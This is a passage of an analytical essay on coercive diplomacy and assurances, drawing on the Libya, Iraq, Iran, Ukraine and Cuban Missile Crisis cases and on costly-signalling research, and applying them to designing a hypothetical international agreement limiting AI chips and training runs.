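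Soon afterwards they seized parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a ship bound for Libya. They kept the seizure secret and took the evidence to Qaddafi's intelligence chief. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts, though it continued to mislead them about much of its nuclear work. On November 20 the CIA presented a recording of Khan discussing enrichment with the head of the Libyan programme. During a second visit, in December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over designs for a warhead.

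Pauly argues that by sharing what they knew, Libya's coercers reassured it that a confession would tell them little new. Qaddafi's son later said the discreet handling of the seizure had persuaded his father that they were acting in good faith. But the evidence was also a threat. According to a Libyan transcript of the November meeting, the CIA's Stephen Kappes remarked that in other circumstances the American secretary of state might have talked about it at the UN. Showing the Libyans the evidence may therefore have raised p as well as lowering q.

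In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't* (2019), Pauly called the third remedy "reducing visibility", which meant letting a target deny its concessions so that it did not look weak. The private talks with Libya shared knowledge and reduced visibility at the same time, so they do not show which mattered more. Kamil's defection is more useful for separating the two, because Iraq made new admissions even though its coercers did nothing to reduce visibility. Even so, Iraq may have concluded that there was no point in denying what its coercers already knew.

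### What happened to Libya afterwards

The bargain was later broken. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Libya in May 2006, and Britain signed a letter that June promising not to use force against Libya. In 2011, after Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising, American and British air power helped overthrow him. Judging by the memoirs of those involved, none of Barack Obama's senior advisers raised the 2003 agreement when they debated whether to intervene. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

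This is consistent with Pauly's explanation of why Libya gave way in 2003, since Qaddafi acted on what he believed at the time, but it shows that the remedies were insufficient. They eased his fear of an immediate attack but did not restrain the governments in office eight years later. As he had suspected, he was disarmed and then attacked. A coercer that relies on these methods alone may persuade a state to accept a risk that the coercer has done nothing to reduce.

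Other governments noticed what happened to Libya. In 2018 North Korean state media said the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up by force. Iran nevertheless accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's fall. In an interview with Edel-Hänni (2018), Reid Pauly suggested that reputation may therefore matter less than Washington thinks. But the United States abandoned the Iran deal as well, so a state now considering an AI agreement has two broken bargains to weigh.

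### An amnesty for first declarations

An AI agreement could create a cheater's dilemma as soon as it asked states to list their chips. Some governments might have bought chips from smugglers, or have trained models above the ceiling after promising not to. A full list would expose them and their suppliers to penalties and show rivals where to attack. A partial list would be safer at first, but any chips found later would look like evidence of continued cheating.

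An amnesty could make it less risky for states to declare honestly. For a fixed period, perhaps six months, each state would declare its chips, however it had obtained them, along with its large data centres and any models it had trained above the ceiling. The other members would agree not to punish anything declared in time, and not to use the declaration to justify sanctions over something else. That promise would also have to cover prosecutions under national export laws. Otherwise, a government could keep its word under the agreement while its prosecutors charged the companies named in the declaration. Each declaring state would also have to protect its own officials and engineers. Declared chips would go into monitored facilities. After the deadline, a state found with undeclared chips would face the full penalty, with some allowance for honest mistakes.

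South Africa got something close to an unannounced amnesty. After joining the treaty in 1991, it declared several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium but did not say that it had built bombs, and the IAEA did not ask. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, a former head of its atomic energy corporation. The inspectors concentrated on whether all the material was there. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the arsenal in March 1993, and inspectors then checked the records and confirmed that South Africa had dismantled it. Even with this cooperation, the agency took until 2010 to confirm that no significant quantity of material was missing.

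AI inspectors could likewise begin by locating a state's chips and leave aside why it bought them. They could not ignore the past entirely, because a model from a forbidden training run can still be copied and used, so states would have to declare such models and keep the training records. The amnesty should also begin before states have had time to destroy records. Iraq got rid of its forbidden weapons but destroyed its records too, and so lost the means to prove it had disarmed.

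If governments knew an amnesty was coming, they might rush to buy chips or finish training runs before it began, so it should cover only what they did before a date that had already passed when it was announced. Cheaters might also follow Kamil's advice and declare only what others had already discovered. Sharing intelligence makes this easier, because a government that sees everything the coalition knows also learns what the coalition has missed. The coalition could instead share only a sample of its intelligence and check the declaration against chip sales and electricity use. A second amnesty would be risky too, because states would begin to expect a third. The enforcing states could also abuse an amnesty by using honest declarations to justify new demands, and a few such cases would probably be enough to stop states from declaring honestly.

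### Telling the fears apart

Negotiators can look at what the other side asks for and test one fear at a time with small offers, even though they will not have recordings of its private meetings. The signs below come mostly from the three nuclear cases, and the tests are suggestions for AI talks.

| Fear | Signs | A small test |
|---|---|---|
| The coercer is insincere | Asks for a non-aggression pledge; says that nothing it does will matter | Drop any demand that threatens the government's survival |
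| One punishment serves several demands | Asks which penalties a concession would end; keeps raising other disputes | List in writing the chip controls that would end |
| A spoiler will punish anyway | Asks who has authority; follows elections and allies' statements closely | Bring the legislator or ally it fears into a meeting |
| Compliance will reveal guilt | Accepts future limits but avoids questions about the past; admits only what others have found | Privately show it some of what the coalition knows |

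None of these signs is conclusive. A state that admits only what others have found may be afraid of punishment for an old programme, or it may be protecting one that is still running. Iraq, which had destroyed its weapons, and Libya, which was still buying equipment, behaved in much the same way for a time. A state may also have several fears at once, so a test that addresses only one of them could fail.

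A target may also cite a real fear as an excuse. In February 1987 South Africa effectively broke off talks with the IAEA, complaining of punitive sanctions and boycotts. The complaint was accurate, but the committee guiding the country's weapons programme had already decided that the talks should be "delayed and dragged for as long as possible". If a coalition removes the obstacle a government has named and the government promptly names another, the government may be stalling because it values the programme too much for any assurance to change its decision.

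## Making a promise believable with tied hands, hostages and guarantors

Once the enforcing states know what a target fears, they still have to make it believe their promise. A coercer can make the same promise whether or not it plans to keep it, so the target learns little from the promise alone. The usual remedies either leave the coercer worse off if it breaks the promise or let someone else decide whether it is kept.

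### Four kinds of cost

A costly signal is an action that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually by losing support among voters. When George H. W. Bush said of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, "This will not stand," he made it embarrassing for himself to accept the invasion. Leaders sink costs when they take on an expense at once that they can't recover later. The standard example is mobilising troops, which a government with little interest in the dispute would avoid. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

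*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds, distinguished by when a government pays and whether its later conduct changes the cost. A government pays installment costs later, whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend that ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base with twenty warheads. A government pays reducible costs at once but recovers some of their value if it follows through. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive in peacetime but would save lives in a war, so a government that has built them would lose less by carrying out a threat to fight.

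Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried one kind of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, and Quek scored their answers from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
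|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat significantly more believable than a costless one only when the cost was reducible. A high cost did so for every type of cost except installments, where the improvement was not statistically significant.

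Comparisons between the four kinds are less reliable. At a cost of 0, respondents read in all four descriptions that X had nothing to lose, yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have shifted ratings by more than a point. Much of the apparent advantage of reducible costs comes from their low rating at a cost of 0, and at high cost tied hands did about as well.

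The experiment also concerned threats, and some steps that make a threat believable make a promise harder to believe. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in mainstream research and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states would rather spend the money on improving their chances of winning a war or paying part of its cost in advance. Such preparations can raise q, the chance of punishment after compliance, as well as p, the chance of punishment after defiance.

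In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to a possible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to this promise. A government that intends to break its promise gains more from being believed than an honest one does, so it will accept any cost that an honest government would. Only a cost that depends on later conduct gives it a reason to keep the promise.

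The argument seems to hold for more ordinary promises too, except when a coercer may be looking for a pretext for war. Such a coercer would prefer defiance, so the target can learn something about the coercer's intentions even from a sunk cost.

### Promises backed by voters

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, modelled promises that tie a leader's hands. The leader publicly promises not to attack if the other side does not challenge, and suffers politically at home for breaking the promise. Suppose that attacking a state that has not challenged would be worth 30 to the leader. If the political harm from voters' anger would be 40, the attack is no longer worthwhile. If it would be only 20, the leader still gains 10 by attacking, and a target that knows this should not rely on the promise.

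In Cebul and colleagues' model, threats are useful in most disputes because they raise the smallest share of the disputed good that a state will accept, which wins it a better deal. Assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, either because the two sides place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting between them. An assurance lowers the smallest share the challenger will accept. A public promise is therefore a real concession, because the leader who gives it can no longer hold out for as much.

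Both conditions could arise over AI. A government might see little value in half an advanced AI programme, and a state that stops training large models may fall behind one that continues. On this reasoning, assurances would matter more in an AI agreement than in a dispute over something like tariffs, where the two sides can usually agree on a figure between their positions.

Kydd and McManus also consider false assurances, and one of their cases is the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. Hitler said publicly that September that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, but he occupied Prague the following March. He had no free electorate to fear, and even a free electorate probably would not always have punished him. Patell and Guest make the same point about the United States, where voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the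 country appears to benefit.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether voters punish leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict. An earlier study by Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who did so. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in summer 2021. Respondents still punished a leader who threatened to fight and then backed down, but they supported one who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. If that result is typical, voters do more to enforce threats than promises, which is the opposite of what a coercer needs when its target doubts its promises.

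The target also has to recognise that a leader who backs down would suffer politically at home. In a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, Takei, Moon and Imada, in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, found that people in a threatened country do recognise this about the other side's leader. Leaders may see this differently. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found little evidence that the prospect of such political damage played a crucial part in any of them.

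Tying hands this way requires publicity, since voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard. This is a problem for secret talks like those with Libya in 2003. Secrecy kept spoilers away, but if the talks had collapsed, the leaders could have gone back on what they had said in private with little political damage.

### Hostages and escrow

A coercer can also back its promise by handing over something valuable. In 1748 Britain promised to return the fortress of Louisbourg, in what is now Canada, to France, and sent two noblemen to France as hostages until it did so. Governments today are more likely to use escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it once the agreed conditions are met.

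Escrow can serve as a deposit that the promiser loses if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest count this as a reducible cost, because the promiser hands over the property at the start and gets it back by keeping the promise. Suppose again that a coercer would gain 30 by punishing a state that has complied. A deposit of 40 removes the temptation only if the coercer thinks the chance that the holder will keep the deposit after a broken promise is above 75 percent, since 0.75 × 40 is 30. A reliable holder can therefore matter as much as a large deposit. It also helps if the holder has no use for the asset, because a holder that wants it may be too quick to find a violation.

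Escrow can also put the promised benefit beyond the promiser's reach. The United States and Iran used it in both ways in the Algiers Accords of January 1981, which freed 52 Americans whom Iran had held since the US embassy in Tehran was seized in November 1979. Jimmy Carter had responded by freezing about $12 billion of Iranian assets. By the end, neither side wanted to move first, because the other might then keep the money or the hostages it held.

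Algeria acted as the go-between. On January 20 the United States moved almost $8 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could leave the account as soon as Algeria certified that the hostages were safely out of Iran. About $3.7 billion then went to pay off Iran's loans from groups of banks, and $1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts. Iran received the remaining amount, about $2.9 billion. Neither government had to trust the other for more than a few hours, and the United States had no further decision to make once the planes had left.

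The Accords also dealt with American companies that could have spoiled the deal, because they were suing Iran and had persuaded courts to tie up its assets. Carter cancelled their hold on the assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that July. The companies' claims went to a new nine-member tribunal in The Hague. Each government chose three members, and the other three were neutral. To guarantee that it would pay the tribunal's awards, Iran agreed to have $1 billion of its money placed in a security account at a Dutch bank and to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Americans eventually received more than $2.5 billion through the tribunal.

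Iran stopped topping up the account in late 1992, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its obligation, though by then the tribunal had dealt with nearly all the private American claims. The Accords also began with an American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. No deposit backed that pledge, and Iran later filed a claim accusing the United States of breaking it. Escrow suits promises about money or anything else that someone can count and store, but it is much harder to design for a promise to leave a government alone.

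The United States and Iran tried a similar arrangement in 2023, and it failed. Pauly recounts that they agreed in August that Iran would release five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue in South Korean bank accounts. The money would go to Qatar, which would oversee how Iran drew on it. In September Iran released the prisoners and the money reached Qatar. On October 7 Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked southern Israel. Iran had not yet used any of the money, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze it again.

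In both cases the money sat in a country friendly to the United States, so its location does not explain the difference. In 1981 a single certificate released billions of dollars on the same day. In 2023 Iran was to draw on the money gradually, under American supervision, for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Within a day Iran had delivered everything it promised, while Washington could still change its mind weeks later. Many Americans would say it had good reason to. But the exchange concerned prisoners, and Iran lost the benefit over a different dispute, so the episode also shows several demands becoming tied to one punishment.

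The parties to an AI agreement would have to consider this when choosing a holder. Exporting states might leave chips with a third country for a state that had accepted limits. If the third country depended on those exporters for its own chips, it would be in much the same position as Qatar.

### Guarantors

A guarantor promises to act against whichever side breaks a bargain. The political scientist Barbara Walter made the best-known case for guarantors in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because the two sides usually have to disband or merge their armies, and whichever disarms first has no protection if the other cheats. She found that talks usually failed unless an outside power agreed to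 enforce the settlement, and succeeded when one did.

Guarantors may have chosen to join settlements that already looked promising, which would make their effect look larger than it was. Walter also set demanding conditions for a guarantor. It needs its own interest in keeping the peace and enough force to punish either side, and it should show its commitment, for instance by stationing troops.

Pauly doubts that the remedy would work for coercion between states, because no authority stands above a strong coercer. It is hard to think of a country that could have punished the United States for breaking its word to Libya.

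Ukraine's experience shows what can happen when a promise falls short of Walter's conditions. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Pauly counts the pressure on Ukraine to give up the warheads as a case of successful coercion. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances when it joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations as compensation. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

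The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight, like the one the United States has to its NATO allies.

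Russian troops took control of Crimea in early 2014, and Russia annexed it that March. Ukraine asked for consultations. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was also in the city, stayed away. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had made no commitments. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. In February 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky called for consultations again. Russia invaded five days later and vetoed another resolution the day after that. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but they did not send troops to fight.

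Pauly lists Ukraine among the victims of broken assurances. Russia broke its promises outright, while the United States and Britain had never promised much. Russia was the state most likely to attack Ukraine, yet it was one of those giving the assurances, and it held a veto in the UN Security Council, which was supposed to respond. It had also put up nothing that it would lose by attacking. Ukraine therefore had no guarantor of the kind Walter describes, so its case is weak evidence against using them.

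An AI agreement led by the United States and China could repeat this arrangement. A small country that gave up a large training project might receive promises from both powers, including the one it feared. The other power's promise would be worth something only if it specified how that power would respond to a breach. Even then, the small country would have to believe that one great power would confront the other on its behalf.

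### Binding the next government

Most such promises have to outlast the leaders who make them. Patell and Guest point out that the standard signalling models treat a state's intentions as fixed, whereas governments change their personnel and sometimes their aims. A sincere signal from one president can therefore be weak evidence of the next president's intentions.

A treaty offers some protection. In the United States it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which normally means support from both parties. But a president can leave a treaty more easily than join one. Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, as it did in December 2023 when it passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without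 the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

A president can make an executive agreement alone, which is faster than a treaty but leaves the next president freer to abandon it. The Algiers Accords were an executive agreement. Ronald Reagan became president on the day the hostages left Iran, and his administration decided after a review to honour the agreement. By then most of the escrowed money had gone to Iran and the banks, so abandoning the deal would have recovered little of it.

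The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had even less legal protection, since the Obama administration treated it as a set of political commitments. In March 2015, before the deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

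A Security Council resolution can bind every member of the UN, and no single government can repeal it. To replace it, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. This can be valuable to a state under UN sanctions, because once the Council lifts them, any one of those five can normally block their return. A resolution gives much less protection against sanctions that countries impose under their own laws. The United States left the Iran deal even though the Council had endorsed it in 2015.

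The protection also depends on a permanent member's willingness to use its veto. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained, and the Security Council authorised the use of force in Libya less than eight years after lifting its earlier sanctions on the country.

Chip controls are national measures, so a resolution would probably help less than a change in the exporting states' own laws. A legislature could reverse that change only by voting again, and a president could not reverse it alone. A benefit the target has already received protects it better than any of these forms.

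### Who can defeat each device

The assurance dilemma applies to these devices too. Pauly compares assurance to throwing away, breaking or locking up a stick, after which the target may doubt that the coercer can still use it. A device that penalised the coercer only for punishing a compliant state would avoid this problem, but someone has to decide whether the target has complied. A coercer that would lose a large deposit if that judge disagreed with it may leave an uncertain violation unpunished.

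| Device | Who can defeat it | How it may weaken the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Voters who do not mind a breach, or a leader who does not need their support | The leader may hesitate to punish a doubtful violation |
| Escrow or deposit | The holder, or a state that can put pressure on the holder | The coercer may fear losing the deposit |
| Guarantor | A guarantor that will not fight, or that is itself the danger | The guarantor may protect a target that is cheating |
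| Treaty | A president who withdraws, or a legislature that will not carry it out | Its procedures may delay punishment |
| Executive agreement | The next president | Very little, because it is so easy to abandon |
| Security Council resolution | Nine members, if no permanent member uses its veto | A veto may block new penalties |
| Record of restraint | A new leader, or one conspicuous breach | No noticeable effect in the 2018 experiment |

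A record of restraint towards states that complied is the one device that does not weaken the threat, as the 2018 experiment with an imagined Chinese threat suggested. A coercer can punish every state that defies it and still build such a record by leaving compliant states alone.

Cebul and colleagues give Otto von Bismarck as an example of a leader who built a reputation for restraint. After defeating Austria and France, he took no Austrian territory and committed Germany to treaties meant to show that it wanted nothing more. They credit this diplomacy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. Bismarck had proved in two wars that Germany would fight, so restraint did not make him look weak. He did annex most of Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, which helps explain why he reassured Austria more successfully than France.

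Such a record suggests that the coercer's aims are limited. It also gives the coercer something to lose, since a state that expects to make more demands in future will want the next target to believe its promises. This incentive disappears if the coercer becomes so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Records also carry less weight over time, and some are tied more to a leader than to a country.

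The states enforcing a new AI agreement would start with their existing records, which for the United States include its dealings with Libya and Iran. Cebul and colleagues note that a single prominent action can establish a reputation. The coalition's treatment of the first government to shut down a forbidden training run under pressure would therefore be important. The coalition would have good reason to lift its penalties on time and in public, even if it disliked that government for other reasons.

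## How a pledge and a secret trade ended the Cuban Missile Crisis

No treaty, deposit or guarantor backed the American promises that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, and the United States refused to put one of them in writing. The Soviet Union accepted them anyway and removed its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Both governments have since released many of their records, so historians can follow the bargaining almost hour by hour.

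The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent the missiles to Cuba. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) gives him two motives. He believed, with good reason, that John F. Kennedy's administration wanted to destroy Fidel Castro's government. The administration had launched an invasion of Cuba in 1961, then turned to sabotage and assassination attempts. Khrushchev also wanted Americans to learn how it felt to have enemy missiles pointed at them. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the United States had sent 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles to Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and 30 to Italy. On October 22 Kennedy told the public about the missiles in Cuba, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. American forces prepared to bomb the sites and invade.

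### The offers of October 25 to 28

Khrushchev was ready to bargain within three days. On October 25 he told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that they might have to remove the missiles. In return, he wanted "firm guarantees and pledges" that the United States would not attack Cuba, according to notes of the meeting in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962). He thought this would save Cuba for another two or three years, and his colleagues all agreed. A second set of notes, *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), shows that he was also willing to let UN inspectors check the dismantling.

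In a private letter to Kennedy on October 26, 1962, Khrushchev wrote that only the threat of an American attack had led him to arm Cuba. He said that if Kennedy declared that the United States would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who did, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there. He offered to send no more weapons but did not quite promise to remove the missiles.

The next day he asked for more. He told the Presidium that the Americans probably would not bring themselves to invade. If they also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "we will end up victorious" (*Presidium Protocol 62*, 1962). In his letter of October 27, 1962, which Moscow broadcast by radio, he asked Kennedy to remove the missiles from Turkey but did not mention Pakistan. He also proposed that the Soviet Union promise not to invade Turkey, that the United States promise not to invade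 Cuba, and that UN representatives inspect both withdrawals.

Kennedy replied that evening, October 27, 1962, in a public telegram that did not mention Turkey. He offered to end the blockade and give assurances against an invasion once the UN had arrangements in place to ensure that the weapons left and stayed away.

Meanwhile his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. A Soviet missile had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Robert Kennedy warned that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them", according to his memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1962). According to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry (1962), Kennedy also said that some American generals were "itching for a fight". He then repeated the president's offer to end the blockade and not invade Cuba.

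Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey. According to his cable, Robert Kennedy answered that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He added that removing them would take four or five months because NATO had formally approved their deployment, and that the president could say nothing about it in public. In his own memorandum, Robert Kennedy wrote instead that he had told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo". Someone crossed out by hand a sentence in the memorandum that mentioned the four or five months.

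In a broadcast message on October 28, 1962, Khrushchev announced that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles and ship them home. He gave Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba as the reason and did not mention Turkey. Kennedy replied the same day and called the two leaders' letters "firm undertakings".

| Part of the bargain | Content | Public at the time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
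| Threat | Air strikes on the missile sites and an invasion of Cuba, on top of the blockade | The blockade was public, but Robert Kennedy gave the bluntest warning in private | Kennedy lifted the blockade on November 20, 1962 |
| Assurance | No invasion of Cuba | Yes | Informal, but the United States did not invade during the Cold War |
| Reward | Removal of the Jupiters from Turkey | No | The last one came down on April 24, 1963 |

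*The Art of Coercion* treats the pledge as a coercive assurance, meaning a promise to withhold the threatened attack, and the removal of the Jupiters as a carrot. The distinction is useful, but the pledge was also partly a reward. Khrushchev had feared an invasion before there were any missiles in Cuba to provoke one, and the pledge gave Cuba protection it had lacked that spring. Because he expected the pledge to last beyond the crisis, it was a security guarantee as well. The case is therefore weaker evidence for the power of assurance alone than it first appears.

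### Why the pledge stayed informal

Kennedy had made his pledge depend on UN verification in Cuba, but only Castro could admit the inspectors, and Khrushchev had not consulted him about the settlement. On October 28 Castro publicly rejected inspection, and U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, failed to change his mind. Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* describes the talks that Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, held with the angry Cuban leadership from November 3 to 12. With no inspectors in Cuba, the Soviets uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American planes and ships could count them.

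The United States also pressed Moscow to remove Soviet Il-28 bombers, which Moscow said it had given to Cuba. The Soviets probably saw this as the kind of new demand that a target fears after making a concession. The Americans could point out that Kennedy had asked for the removal of all weapons "capable of offensive use", though he had not named the bombers. According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*, Kennedy lifted the blockade immediately after the Soviets agreed on November 20 to withdraw the bombers.

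By then Moscow was worried about the American pledge. On November 3 Dobrynin complained that the Americans were avoiding spelling out their commitment, according to a memorandum by the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson (1962). On December 11 Khrushchev asked Kennedy to register the pledge with the UN and said he expected it to outlast Kennedy's time in office. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had already kept its promise, while the American one was long-term and could not be demonstrated in the same way. Kennedy replied that he still needed assurances that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would not attack its neighbours. The two governments never agreed on a text.

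In August 1970 the Soviet government asked the Nixon administration whether the 1962 understanding still stood. A memorandum prepared for Nixon, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, nevertheless confirmed it. The following month, American reconnaissance planes photographed construction at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast, that officials took for a Soviet submarine base. After Kissinger protested, the Soviets said they were not building one and would keep to the understanding. The Nixon administration replied that the understanding ruled out a base for submarines armed with nuclear missiles, a condition nobody had spelled out in 1962.

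The United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War, but it kept its trade embargo and resumed sabotage on the island in 1963. The pledge therefore protected Castro from an invasion but not from other attempts to weaken or remove him. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it was no longer clear who could hold the United States to the pledge.

Pauly suggests in a note that the pledge may have been more believable because both sides could go back on the deal, the United States by invading and the Soviet Union by sending missiles again. On October 25, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the missiles could reappear in Cuba if necessary. But the pledge may have held simply because an invasion would have meant heavy losses, and later presidents might have avoided one without any promise.

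### How the Jupiters left Turkey

The reward was easier to deliver than many others because Kennedy already wanted to remove the Jupiters, which were outdated and vulnerable to attack. *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, written by several of his former advisers for Time, explains that he had also promised nothing that needed a vote in Congress. But he needed Turkey's cooperation and could not tell its government about the trade.

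Turkey's military chiefs regarded the missiles as a sign that the United States would defend their country. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how American officials persuaded them to accept a "modernization", in which submarines carrying Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean instead. The Americans also offered early delivery of fighter-bombers, and the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid. One of the submarines visited the Turkish port of Izmir on April 14, 1963, the day before crews began taking down the Jupiters. Robert Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in four or five months, and the last one came down on April 24, almost six months after his promise. The Americans removed the missiles in Italy as well, which made the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous.

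Khrushchev had tried to get the agreement on Turkey in writing. He set it out in a secret letter to President Kennedy on October 28, 1962, and accepted that it should remain confidential. Robert Kennedy returned the letter two days later. According to Dobrynin's telegram of October 30, 1962, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but said such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He could offer only his word, and pointed out that his brother had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand.

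Robert Kennedy's record of this meeting also contradicts Dobrynin's. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he wrote that he had again ruled out any deal over Turkey and that Dobrynin had said he understood. Dobrynin's version is more believable because Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy adviser who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted in 1989 that the diary it was based on was "very explicit" that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal, and that he had cut those passages from the memoir.

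### What decided Khrushchev

Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev gave way because of the pledge, the trade or the fear of war. In the compliance condition, fear of war makes pH large, the pledge lowers q, and the trade adds rR. All three would have pushed him towards compliance, so the dispute is about which of them were necessary.

The best evidence that the pledge mattered is that Khrushchev chose it as his condition for removing the missiles on October 25, before he had asked for anything in Turkey. The order of the notes in *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) also supports this. On October 28 the Presidium agreed to dismantle the missiles, and Khrushchev began dictating his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report of the meeting with Robert Kennedy appears only later in the notes, although they are brief and may not give the exact order of events. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali,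 who worked in the Russian archives, found that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's public offer, without the trade. The political scientist Robert Jervis also thought the pledge would have been enough. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls this a minority view but adopts it.

Those who credit the trade with ending the crisis can cite the secret letter in which Khrushchev told Kennedy that all the proposals in his own public message "took into account" the agreement on Turkey. This is direct evidence, but Khrushchev wrote the letter to hold Kennedy to the promise, so he had a reason to exaggerate the trade's importance.

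Kennedy also expected to have to make the trade. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, the historian Sheldon Stern uses recordings of the White House meetings to show that Kennedy repeatedly told his advisers Khrushchev would return to the demand about Turkey. Kennedy also worked with Rusk on a fallback plan in which the UN would propose a public trade. This contradicts the popular account that he cleverly answered Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second. However, the recordings show only what Kennedy thought Khrushchev wanted, and Kennedy may have been wrong.

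Fear of war best explains the timing of Khrushchev's acceptance. On October 27 he thought an American attack unlikely. By the next day, the plane had been lost and Castro had warned him that an invasion was close. Khrushchev opened that day's Presidium meeting by reporting that he had ordered a retaliatory strike in case the Americans attacked. He broadcast his acceptance and wrote that he wanted to end the conflict "as rapidly as possible". But fear of an imminent attack does not explain why he was already willing to withdraw the missiles on October 25, when he told his colleagues that the Americans would not attack Cuba. He may have had a more general fear of escalation, since he also said that if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too.

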